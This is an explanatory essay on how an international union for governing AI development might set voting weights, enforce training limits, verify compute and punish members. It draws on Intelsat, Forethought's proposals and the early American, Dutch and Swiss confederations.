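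Tying votes to a member's strength causes further problems if strength can grow quickly. Suppose the votes in the example are proportional to computing power, and A's computing power doubles from 45 to 90. A now has 90 of 145 votes, or 62 per cent. It can pass anything alone, even if the quota is 61 per cent, and B and C have no voting power although their computing power hasn't changed. The rule also gives each member another reason to build as much computing power as possible, which is a bad incentive in a union meant to restrain a race.

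### Remedies for a dominant member

The table shows what some common remedies would do once A has reached 90.

| Rule | Who can pass a decision? | Voting power of A, B and C | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes follow computing power, simple majority | A alone, or with others | 100%, 0%, 0% | B and C have no say |
| A's votes capped at 40 per cent | Any two members | One third each | B and C can outvote a member stronger than both together |
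| Votes follow the square root of computing power | Any two members | One third each | Stops working if A keeps growing |
| Double majority: most votes and two of three members | A with B or C | 60%, 20%, 20% | A can block everything |
| A veto for every member | All three together | One third each | Any member can block everything |

A cap on votes is the simplest remedy, but it leaves a gap between a strong member's votes and its real strength, so that member might decide that it would do better outside the union. A company could also split itself into two nominally separate firms, each below the cap, which a state can't easily do.

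Square-root weights come from a proposal for the European Union known as the Jagiellonian Compromise. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (2018) explains that each state's votes would be proportional to the square root of its population, with a quota chosen to bring voting power as close as possible to voting weight. Applied to computing power, square-root weights only delay the point at which a growing member can decide alone. With ordinary weights and a simple majority, A can do so once its computing power passes 55, the sum of B's and C's. With square-root weights, the threshold is about 104.

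The European Union uses a double majority. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, most laws need the support of at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. At least four states must vote against a proposal to block it, and an abstention counts as a vote against. If the proposal doesn't come from the Commission or the Union's foreign policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72 per cent.

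Such rules make decisions harder to reach. Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, calculate that only 13.2 per cent of the possible combinations of states can pass a law. About 80 per cent of the Union's laws still go through by this method, because governments negotiate until enough of them agree. Adjusting the two thresholds could raise the share of winning combinations to 20.8 per cent without changing any state's power by more than 3.5 per cent. But every rule that makes decisions easier would disadvantage either most of the states or the states where most people live. In 2023 a Franco-German working group suggested 60 per cent for both thresholds, but Petróczy and Csató find that this would strongly favour small states and leave far fewer winning combinations.

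A second chamber can do the same job as a double majority. If the same governments sit in both chambers, with weighted votes in one and equal votes in the other, the system works the same way but requires more meetings. Madison wanted the two branches of a legislature to differ in how they were elected and how they worked. For AI, that might mean one chamber for developers or governments and another for representatives of the public, so that developers who made a deal among themselves would still have to convince the public's representatives.

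Vetoes give each member the most protection but make action hardest. Madison worried that an official with an absolute veto might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. With AI, the effect of a veto depends largely on what happens when members can't agree. A veto protects the most reckless member if members may train any model unless the union forbids it, but it protects the most cautious member if very large training runs need approval. Designers should therefore settle this default before granting vetoes.

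### Intelsat and an AGI project modelled on it

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites, combined several of these methods. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a precedent. The United States had most of the technology and could have built a network alone, but it brought in Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia because it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union.

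Votes depended on use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico were included. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. New members together could receive no more than 17 per cent, so the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

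So the other members had no formal voting power on ordinary questions. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

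Intelsat's founders had agreed to renegotiate its terms, and new ones took effect in 1973. These capped the American share at 40 per cent, regardless of how much of the system the United States used, and added an assembly in which each country had one vote. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental body until it was privatised in 2001, which suggests that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits it could have avoided. But satellites were never likely to make one member stronger than all the others combined, so Intelsat's history doesn't show whether a cap would survive that.

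Forethought has since sketched an "Intelsat for AGI". The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries important for making chips: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would ban frontier training outside it. Votes would follow shares in the project:

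| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting its basic aims, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all the other founders together would have 67 per cent, just enough to pass them.

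Before outsiders buy any of the 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points already allotted, or 67.5 per cent. It could then take even major decisions alone, unless the treaty counted unsold shares towards the total. The same could happen later if companies bought nearly all of the 23 per cent, because their shares carry no votes. The main proposal would prevent this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty leaves that condition out. Forethought warns that the details are almost certainly wrong in places, and this omission is worth correcting because the supermajority is meant to restrain the largest member.

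Some of the plan's checks are physical. The leaders of all the founders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and divide them among the founders, so that using them would require the consent of two-thirds of the group. These checks might restrain the United States more than the formal votes do, if they still worked in a crisis on American soil, where half the computing power would be.

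Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why voting shares should be weighted and fixed. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. If each person had one vote, a country could gain control by increasing its population, perhaps by counting digital citizens. Whether AI systems should vote at all is a separate question. Fixed shares would also solve the problem of A's doubled computing power. But they would gradually stop matching the facts they were based on, as Forethought admits, and after a few decades of uneven growth they could look as arbitrary as one vote per country.

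### Admission, exit and amendment

Each new member changes the power of the existing ones. Petróczy and Csató cite a study of European enlargement which found that Turkey's accession would reduce the voting power of the five largest current members by almost a fifth. Large members therefore have a reason to keep big applicants out, even when admitting them would make the union safer. Intelsat's limit on the votes of new members reassured its founders but made latecomers second-class members. Forethought's draft requires a major decision to exclude a willing applicant, so admission is the default. That makes it easier to bring in a rival such as China, but harder to refuse a country that the others distrust.

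Power also shifts when a member leaves. Britain's exit from the European Union mostly strengthened the large members, but one more exit would have the opposite effect. A law would still need the support of 15 states, because 55 per cent of 26 rounds up to 15, while the number of members would fall from 27 to 26. This would make the test that counts every state equally harder to meet, which favours small states.

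A right to leave protects members against encroachment, but it helps the strongest members most. If A holds 62 per cent of the computing power, it can threaten to leave and win concessions it couldn't get by voting, while the others may not much mind if C leaves. Without such a right, a small member could be stuck in a union that has turned against it. One compromise is a long notice period during which the departing member must still obey the limits on training, though somebody would have to enforce them. Dividing and encrypting the weights would also help, because a country that left would take only a fragment of the common model.

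Amendment rules determine how firmly the division of powers is entrenched. Requiring unanimity protects it best, but lets one member block a necessary amendment, as happened in some earlier leagues. Forethought's draft would let members amend the treaty by a two-thirds vote, which is more flexible, but a country that ever held two-thirds of the votes could then rewrite every other member's rights. It would be safer to require the consent of most members as well as most votes to change the division of powers, and to let the centre change technical details, such as the threshold for training runs, by a quicker procedure.

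Another option is to let the whole agreement expire. Forethought proposes a treaty that a permanent one would replace within five years of the arrival of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. It argues that people will know more by then and will have AI to help them. Intelsat did the same because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The United States got control at the start in exchange for weaker terms later, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. A country that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make that trade. If it did sign, it might be strong enough by the deadline to refuse any new terms it disliked.

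## What makes members keep the bargain?

Voting rules achieve little if a member that loses a vote can ignore the result. No outside power enforces most federal constitutions, so members will keep the bargain only if it benefits them or if the other members can penalize them for breaking it.

The two dilemmas of federalism arise from the choice of who enforces the rules. Suppose an AI union limits training runs and trusts its members to report their own. Each member is then tempted to shirk by exceeding the limit in secret. An inspectorate with staff in every data centre and the ability to cut the power would stop most shirking, but whoever ran it could also threaten to shut down members for how they voted. If the members weaken the inspectorate to protect themselves, shirking becomes easier again. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (de Figueiredo,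 McFaul and Weingast, 2007) argues that a federation can solve both problems at once, but only in some circumstances.

### When does cheating pay?

In a model of a union with no centre, members meet in repeated rounds, and in each round a member either keeps the rules or cheats. Its payoff is R for keeping the rules, T for cheating undetected, and P once the others have begun to punish it. T is the largest payoff and P the smallest. The discount factor, d, measures how much the member cares about the future. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

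Suppose the others respond to any cheating by refusing to cooperate with the offender ever again, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. A member that always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A member that cheats gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good if

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

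If the others take k rounds to notice, the cheat collects T in each of those rounds before its payoff falls to P. The same comparison then gives

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

When k is 3, d must be at least the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79. If a round is a month and inspectors come once a year, k is 12 and the threshold for d is about 0.94. If inspectors instead have a one-in-ten chance each round of noticing a continuing violation, the threshold is about 0.91. So a union can get more cooperation from the same members, with the same penalties, by catching violations sooner.

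These results assume that payoffs stay the same, that nobody knows of a last round, and that members never punish an innocent member. They also assume that members punish a cheat even when doing so hurts them, and that the cheat can't use its head start to escape punishment.

AI makes nearly all of these assumptions harder to meet. The discount factor has to include the chance that there will be a next round. A government might value the next round at 0.95 of this one but see a one-in-five chance that someone's breakthrough will end the game first. Its effective discount factor is then 0.76, which is enough to sustain cooperation if the others detect cheating after one round, but not if detection takes three. If cheating brings a lasting advantage, P rises, and once P is as high as R, cooperation isn't worthwhile however patient the members are. The obvious punishment for a member that breaks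 a limit on training is for everyone else to start training too, but that restarts the race the union was meant to stop, so the offender may doubt that they will do it.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. In De Figueiredo and Weingast's model, each member can contribute one unit to a common good. The total grows by some factor, and all members share it equally whether they contributed or not. If the factor is 1.5, two members need a discount factor of at least 0.33 to sustain cooperation, three need 0.5 and six need 0.6. The threshold rises because a member of a large group barely reduces its own share by contributing nothing. Cooperation is harder still if members can't tell who has contributed. The American states had this problem before 1787, when many left Congress's requests for money unpaid.

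De Figueiredo and Weingast conclude that a union needs a central authority only when its members can't cooperate without one. A few patient governments that could monitor each other's data centres might not need one, but AI rivals are seldom patient and can't yet monitor each other closely.

### What stops the centre?

In the second part of the model, a central government collects contributions, provides the common good and punishes shirkers. Shirking stops if the government is likely enough to catch it and the penalties are high enough. But the model doesn't determine how the benefits are divided. Almost any division can last, including one in which the government keeps most of the gains, because members accept it as long as they are no worse off than they would be outside the federation.

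The centre can take the most from members that would lose the most by leaving, so members with equal formal status may give up very different amounts to belong to the same union. De Figueiredo and Weingast also assume that a centre that can provide more common goods is harder to leave. Members deciding how much power to grant must therefore weigh better services against a weaker bargaining position later.

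Forethought's Intelsat-style project for building AGI would make leaving harder. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, so most would have no independent programme to return to. The United States would be better placed to leave because half of the computing power would be on its soil, and it could therefore expect better treatment.

Members can also resist the centre together if they agree that it has done something wrong. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can survive opposition from one group but not from two acting together, so he can abuse one group as long as the other stands aside. The other group may stand aside because he gives it a share of the proceeds, or because it thinks he is within his rights.

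Suppose A and B belong to an AI union, and its centre seizes a model worth 3 to B. Each member that resists loses 1, and resistance works only if A and B both resist. If B expects A to do nothing, resisting would raise B's loss from 3 to 4, so B gives in. A has no immediate reason to lose 1 defending B, but it might do so if it expects to be the next victim and thinks B would defend it in return.

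A clear written limit makes joint resistance more likely because members A and B can agree where the line is before either knows who will be the victim. "Inspectors may not copy model weights" works better than "inspectors must act proportionately", which A and B could each interpret to suit themselves. If officials expect joint resistance when they cross the line, it is in their own interest to stay behind it. Weingast calls such a limit self-enforcing. But members can't resist a violation they never discover, and they may not notice that an inspector has copied a file because the original is still there.

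Joint resistance is also too drastic for small offences. Bednar (2012) explains in *The Safeguards of Federalism* that retaliation between governments is the natural sanction in a federation, but it is too damaging to work against minor violations. No one would break up an AI union over a member's training run that exceeded the limit by 2 per cent. The member knows this, so it may go 2 per cent over every time, and others may copy it.

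Bednar proposes combining several safeguards, such as elections, courts, political parties and the division of power within the centre. Each has what *The Robust Federation* calls a trigger point, the level of misconduct at which it imposes a sanction. Trigger points are often set at the wrong level because the safeguard exists mainly for another purpose. Voters, for example, rarely choose a government mainly for its respect for the division of powers. In *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment*, Bednar argues that the political process deters encroachment in average conditions but fails in more extreme ones, when politicians choose policies for their effect on the risk of losing office rather than for their expected benefits. An AI emergency would be one of those extreme conditions.

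Safeguards with different weaknesses can compensate for one another. Automatic fines could deal with small overruns, a court with disputed readings, and joint sanctions with a secret project. In *Theoretically Strong, Empirically Weak?*, Schnabel adds regular negotiation between governments to Bednar's list, though she argues that it prevents abuses better in some federations than in others. Adding a safeguard can do harm if it reacts too easily. A device that cut a data centre's power at every odd reading would punish honest members, who might then want to leave.

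### What would members have to verify?

An AI union would need to know where the chips are, whether anyone has a hidden data centre, what the known data centres are training, and which models they run for users. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a verification scheme is only as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the part where detection is least likely.

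New chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Only three companies make the necessary high-bandwidth memory. They therefore think inspectors could already track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, although they leave out the legal and commercial obstacles.

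Existing chips are more of a problem. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for. A chip's location is easier to check if its owner cooperates. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Because the reply can't travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that these servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

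Whether anyone finds a hidden data centre depends largely on its size. One with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023) draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. A centre a tenth of that size can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The owners of those centres weren't trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state tried to conceal a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents couldn't be ruled out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether sites could also be hidden underwater.

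Research needs far less hardware than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two large language models. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Some ideas work only at large scale, so a secret programme would eventually need to test them on more chips. But each time a union lowers its training threshold to keep up with better algorithms, hidden sites become harder to find.

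Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use large training runs, which aren't dangerous in themselves, as a proxy because nobody understands AI's dangers well enough to write a rule against dangerous training. Even this proxy is hard to check. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use, but says tamper-resistant counters of a chip's calculations still need research. One estimate he cites is that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

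Separate devices attached to existing chips might be quicker. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into an AI chip while it was idle, training a model or running a finished one. He fitted a detector only to the two permitted activities, idling and running a model, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even with five attempts at disguise. Detection this fast would keep k low. The weak point is the initial recording. If the operator secretly trains a model during it, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm later.

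*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record a cluster's network traffic for later checking, though the design is still schematic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think agreements to pool resources for a common goal are verifiable today, because members can see what a shared institution is doing. That favours a joint project over parallel national ones, although members would still need to check that nobody was running a second project in secret.

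Once a model is in use, inspectors would have to confirm that the company is running the version that passed its tests. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes several ways to do this, which require trust in different parties. Running the calculation in a protected area inside a chip is fast but requires trusting the chip's maker. Having several providers repeat the same calculation works if at least one of them is honest. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its private data, doesn't require trusting the hardware but takes a lot of computation.

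Members can know which model is running without knowing whether it is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with two Cold War missiles, one of them banned by treaty, that looked identical from outside but carried different warheads. Inspectors could tell them apart by physical measurement. No comparable measurement can yet predict the harm an AI system will do, so members could agree on all the readings and still disagree about whether anyone had broken the agreement, which is Weingast's coordination problem again.

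People are the source of evidence that needs the least preparation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher suggests copying the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Outside evaluators working inside companies might also notice signs of a violation. Formal inspection powers can be less useful than they look. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

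Good verification could also make encroachment easier. Baker and colleagues warn that it might expose secrets and concentrate information and power. An inspectorate that could read every training run would know more about frontier AI than any member. One answer is a device that reports only whether a rule was broken, without copying the model or data. Another is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action. These measures would ease the conflict between the two dilemmas, because the centre could catch shirkers without learning everything about them.

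### Could penalties restrain the strongest member?

Detecting violations deters members only if a response follows, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze that response. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency investigates apparent violations in the nuclear regime and refers them to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its response, so this route is useless against them.

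The table compares four penalties that an AI union might use.

| Penalty | How soon would it hurt? | Why might the strongest member not mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend its votes | At once | It can act without the union's permission |
| Withhold shared technology | As its own version falls behind | It probably developed most of the technology |
| Withhold chips | Slowly, unless existing chips can be switched off | It already has the most chips |
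| Close markets to its AI | As its revenue falls | The others may need its AI more than it needs their customers |

Votes are the easiest thing to take away, but the offender must not be able to vote in its own case. Under Forethought's plan the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so an ordinary majority could never punish it if it took part. Even when the offender is excluded, its allies may protect it. The European Union's treaties let governments suspend a member's votes for serious and persistent breaches of the Union's values, but all the other members must first agree that the breach exists, so two offenders can protect each other.

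Shared technology gives the union more leverage over members that depend on it. If the members encrypted a common model and divided it among themselves, they could withhold the parts that an offender needed. They would have to do this before the offender assembled a complete copy, because they couldn't take it back afterward. A small member that had closed its own laboratories would fear this penalty much more than the country that trained the model, which could probably train another.

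Chips are the most promising case, because some of the leverage lies with smaller countries. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could together cut off most of the supply even to the United States. But their own companies would lose enormous sales, American firms supply much of the software for designing chips, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support. Each would also be tempted to shirk by leaving the embargo to the others. The threat is weaker against China because American export controls already restrict its access to the best chips. The union might have more success by offering China those chips in return for compliance.

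An embargo on new chips leaves the offender with all its old ones, so off-switches would work faster. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip needs a regularly renewed digital licence and falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when the licence expires. These switches need more research, and many states would refuse to let a foreign authority control them. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would make the switches more acceptable, but nobody has worked out the details. The strongest member could block a shutdown of its own chips if its consent were required. Otherwise, it would have to agree to a system that its rivals could use to disable its economy.

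Market penalties are familiar and easy to adjust, so they suit small offences better than an embargo does. The European Union can already fine AI companies that want European customers. But a ban on a leading company's models also hurts the hospitals and businesses that use them, and the better the models are, the harder those users would press their governments to lift it.

In the earlier formula, suppose the strongest member loses so little from any of these penalties that its payoff under punishment is 2.5 instead of 1. With T = 5 and R = 3 as before, it will cooperate only if its discount factor is at least 0.8, or about 0.93 if detection takes three rounds. A smaller member facing the full penalty needs only 0.5, or about 0.79 with the same delay. The same rules and inspectors could therefore deter the weaker members from cheating but fail to deter the strongest.

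## What happened to leagues with weak centres?

Several unions of states have lacked a reliable way to punish their members. The American states abandoned theirs after eight years, but the Dutch provinces kept theirs for about two centuries and the Swiss cantons for more than five. A weak centre therefore does not by itself make a league fail.

| | United States, 1781–1789 | Dutch Republic, 1579–1795 | Swiss Confederacy, 1291–1848 |
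|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 13 states | 7 provinces | 3 valley communities, growing to 22 cantons |
| Common powers | War, treaties, borrowing | War, treaties, an army and a fleet | Very few until the nineteenth century, then mainly defence and foreign policy |
| Decision rule | 9 states on major questions, all 13 for amendments | All provinces on war, peace and taxes | Mostly consent; from 1815 a majority, or three-quarters for war and alliances |
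| Money | Requests to the states | Fixed quotas, with Holland paying about 58 per cent | No common treasury until the nineteenth century |
| Force against a member | None | Sometimes, by the strongest province | Occasional wars between members |
| End | Peaceful change to a federation | Revolution and a French invasion | Civil war, then a federation |

### The United States under the Articles of Confederation

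The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, gave each state one vote in Congress whatever its size. Congress could not tax anyone, so it worked out how much money it needed, divided the total among the states and asked each legislature to raise its share. As Macmillan's *Confederation and Taxation* explains, this respected the revolution's principle that only people's own representatives should tax them.

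The states paid Congress only part of what it requested, and estimates of how much they paid differ. According to Mount Vernon's *The Articles of Confederation*, Congress received $1.5 million of the $10 million it requested between 1781 and 1787. Financial History (2017) puts compliance at roughly half in 1781 and 1782, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figure. The estimates may differ partly because they count different things, since many people paid their taxes in goods. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Articles of Confederation* notes that no state paid its full share and Georgia paid nothing.

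It is more surprising that the states paid anything. In *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (2000), the political scientist Keith Dougherty models a Congress that produced only benefits every state enjoyed whether it paid or not, and finds that at most one state should have contributed. More did, and in *State Contributions and Private Interests* Dougherty finds that states were more likely to fill their quotas when the army was nearby or when their own citizens held a lot of the public debt. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) tests a similar idea on requests for troops. With one caveat, it supports the view that states contributed when the army protected their own interests, rather than out of duty to the union. The economist Russell Sobel denies that there was a collective action problem at all, and Dougherty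 replies to him in *Defending the Articles of Confederation* (2001).

Some states may also have been too poor to pay, though George Van Cleve, in a book reviewed by the Independent Institute, puts more weight on selfishness than on the post-war depression. But the burden was uneven. When Congress asked for $3 million in 1785, New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the request. Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion* points out that states without major ports had no large income from import duties and were already taxing their farmers heavily. New Jersey's residents also helped fund the governments of New York and Pennsylvania by paying duties on goods that came through those states' ports.

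Alexander Hamilton blamed the union's design more than the states' selfishness or poverty. In *The Federalist 15* (1787), an essay in a series urging New York to ratify a new constitution, he argues that a law without a penalty is only advice. Courts can penalise people who break the law, but penalising a state takes an army. A union that makes laws for governments must therefore tolerate disobedience or go to war. Congress's requests to the states were binding in theory but, in Hamilton's words, "mere recommendations" in practice, so he wanted the union to govern citizens directly.

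Hamilton also describes how non-payment spread. States that had paid more than others asked why they should contribute more than their share, and then cut their own payments. Their only way to penalise the states that had defaulted first was to withhold money, which hurt Congress more than it hurt those states.

Congress tried to get an income of its own. In 1781 it asked for a 5 per cent duty on imports, but according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *Coercive Powers Amendment* (2015), it could only recommend that the states pass the necessary laws. Every state had to agree, but Rhode Island refused in 1782, and Virginia then withdrew its consent. A second plan, in 1783, limited the duty to 25 years and reserved the money for war debts. New York, which earned a large income from its own port, would not accept Congress's terms. In 1786, according to the Tax Foundation, Congress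 considered charging late payers 10 per cent a year and collecting taxes itself, but it never sent these amendments to the states.

The weakness became dangerous that year, when indebted farmers in Massachusetts took up arms in Shays' Rebellion. *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (Cain and Dougherty, 1999) concludes that the states had enough resources to fund a national army. They failed to supply one, and Massachusetts put down the revolt with troops that wealthy Bostonians had helped pay for.

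The new constitution let the centre tax and prosecute people directly. The Articles of Confederation required all thirteen state legislatures to consent to any such change, but the founders ignored that rule and had the constitution take effect once nine states had ratified it.

### The Dutch Republic

The northern provinces of the Netherlands formed their union in 1579, during a revolt against Spain. Each province had one vote in the States General, the common assembly, but its deputies had to refer important questions back to the province, where the towns also had to agree. *The Federalist 20* (Madison and Hamilton, 1787) describes how foreign diplomats exploited this by trying to influence individual towns and provinces. In 1726 such tactics delayed a treaty by a year.

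Holland owed about 58 per cent of the common budget, and the next largest contributor, Friesland, owed about 12. Overijssel owed less than 4 per cent but had an equal vote. When some provinces were late, the others often paid first and tried to recover the money afterwards. Holland could afford to wait for repayment and was strong enough to insist on it, and soldiers sometimes collected the debts. Madison and Hamilton considered this practicable, "though dreadful", where one member is stronger than all the rest and several are too small to resist. They thought it could not work among members of equal strength.

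Holland stayed in the league because it needed the other provinces, which lay between its towns and most of its enemies by land. If any of them had defected on its own, an invader could have got through. The smaller provinces had even less chance of surviving alone. Madison and Hamilton cite the Dutch jurist Grotius's view that only hatred of the Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Spain, had saved his countrymen from the faults of their constitution.

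The stadtholder supplied some of the leadership that the constitution didn't. He commanded the common army, and he was also an official of the individual provinces who could appoint town magistrates under certain rules. This gave him influence over the bodies whose consent the union needed. From 1650 to 1672 and again from 1702 to 1747, most provinces left the post vacant. Holland then took over much of his role, because the other provinces depended on its money.

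The provinces also broke their own unanimity rule when it became too burdensome. Madison and Hamilton report that the States General made peace in 1648 without Zeeland's consent, and in 1688 concluded a treaty on their own authority "at the risk of their heads". They warned that when a constitution gives too little power for an emergency, someone will seize more, and nobody can know in advance whether he will stop there. They suspected that tyranny had grown more often from such seizures than from the full use of large constitutional powers.

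The Dutch Republic survived by improvising, but its problems remained. Four special assemblies tried and failed to reform the constitution, and a plan for a general tax under common control also failed. By the 1780s the country was divided between supporters and opponents of the stadtholder, and Prussian troops restored his authority in 1787. A French army and Dutch revolutionaries overthrew the republic in 1795, and a unitary state soon replaced it. The league's slow decisions probably weakened its defence, but French armies also defeated several centralised monarchies in those years.

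### Switzerland before and in 1848

The Swiss cantons had an even weaker centre. *The Federalist 19* (1787) observes that they had no common treasury, army, currency or court, and doubts that they formed a confederacy. Delegates to their assembly, the Diet, voted as their cantons instructed.

Madison and Hamilton give several reasons why the cantons stayed together anyway. Mountains protected them, and each was too weak to face its neighbours alone. They jointly ruled some subject territories, which none could easily keep without the others. They also promised to help one another against rebellions. When cantons had a dispute, each side chose four judges from neutral cantons, and if the eight disagreed they chose an umpire. The other cantons had to enforce the ruling. The cantons didn't fully trust this arrangement, and in 1683 they made a treaty that obliged the Duke of Savoy to mediate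 in their disputes and, if necessary, to use force.

The league lasted a long time partly because it did little, so the cantons had few expensive duties to shirk. When they disagreed about something important, such as religion, they fought. The Protestant and Catholic cantons later held separate diets and made alliances with opposing foreign powers. Madison and Hamilton concluded that the religious wars had in effect "severed the league". Yet the cantons continued to manage their remaining common business for more than 250 years after the first of those wars, until the French invaded in 1798 and imposed a unitary republic that lasted five years.

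In 1815 the cantons agreed a new treaty, which set contributions of troops and money and let the Diet decide most questions by majority. Conflict then grew between liberal cantons, which wanted a stronger national government, and conservative Catholic ones, which feared what it would do to them. After armed volunteers attacked Lucerne, seven Catholic cantons formed a defensive alliance, the Sonderbund, in 1845.

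The Diet ordered the Sonderbund to dissolve in July 1847, after liberal victories in Geneva and St Gallen had produced a majority, but the alliance refused. The war that followed in November lasted less than four weeks and killed about a hundred people. The Sonderbund cantons had under a fifth of the country's population, and General Guillaume-Henri Dufour, who commanded the Diet's army, took care to limit the damage. Austria and France sympathised with the Sonderbund but had no time to intervene, and revolutions elsewhere in Europe kept them busy the following year.

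The constitution of 1848 moved customs duties, the currency and the post to the centre. It also gave each full canton two seats in a second chamber, so the defeated cantons kept some protection. Fifteen and a half of the 22 cantons accepted it (some cantons consist of two halves that count separately). The Diet then declared it in force for all of them, although the 1815 treaty had no procedure for replacing the treaty without general consent. As in America, turning the league into a federation required breaking the league's own rules.

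### How reliable are Madison and Hamilton's examples?

*The Federalist 18*, *19* and *20* (1787) claim that unions of governments tend to fall apart because the centre cannot control the members. *The Federalist 18* describes the Amphictyonic League of ancient Greece, whose council could on paper fine disobedient cities and raise an army against them, but Athens, Sparta and Thebes dominated it in turn. When the council fined the Phocians for ploughing sacred land and they refused to pay, the cities that backed the council called in Philip of Macedon, who took control of the league. The Achaean League, a later and closer union, governed more moderately than most single cities did, but Rome encouraged its members to leave and then conquered them.

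Later historians think the first example is badly chosen. Edward Freeman argued in his 1863 history of federal government that the Amphictyonic council was a religious body, not a federal government. The Achaean League is a better case, but its centre already controlled war and diplomacy, so being next to Rome explains its fall better than a weak centre does.

Historians judge the Dutch republic more favourably than Madison and Hamilton did. Jonathan Israel's 1995 history describes it as a confederacy in theory but closer to a federal state in practice. By the 1650s Holland could borrow at 4 per cent, more cheaply than most monarchs, which would be surprising if the union had been marked by "imbecility" and discord, as Madison and Hamilton claimed. They were also writing to win a vote, and the Dutch crisis of 1787 made it easy to overlook the republic's previous two centuries.

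Their general lesson, that federal bodies tend towards "anarchy among the members" more than "tyranny in the head", doesn't quite fit their evidence either. Much of the harm they describe came from strong members dominating weak ones. This can happen without a strong centre, and a weak centre can make it worse.

### What carries over to AI

Hamilton's argument applies most directly to a union of states, which would do better to inspect and fine companies itself than to give orders to member governments. Developers are easier to bind than states because they are already subject to courts that could enforce a contract among them. The companies that signed the 2026 White House accord made no such contract, so they put themselves in roughly the same position as the American states, which they could have avoided.

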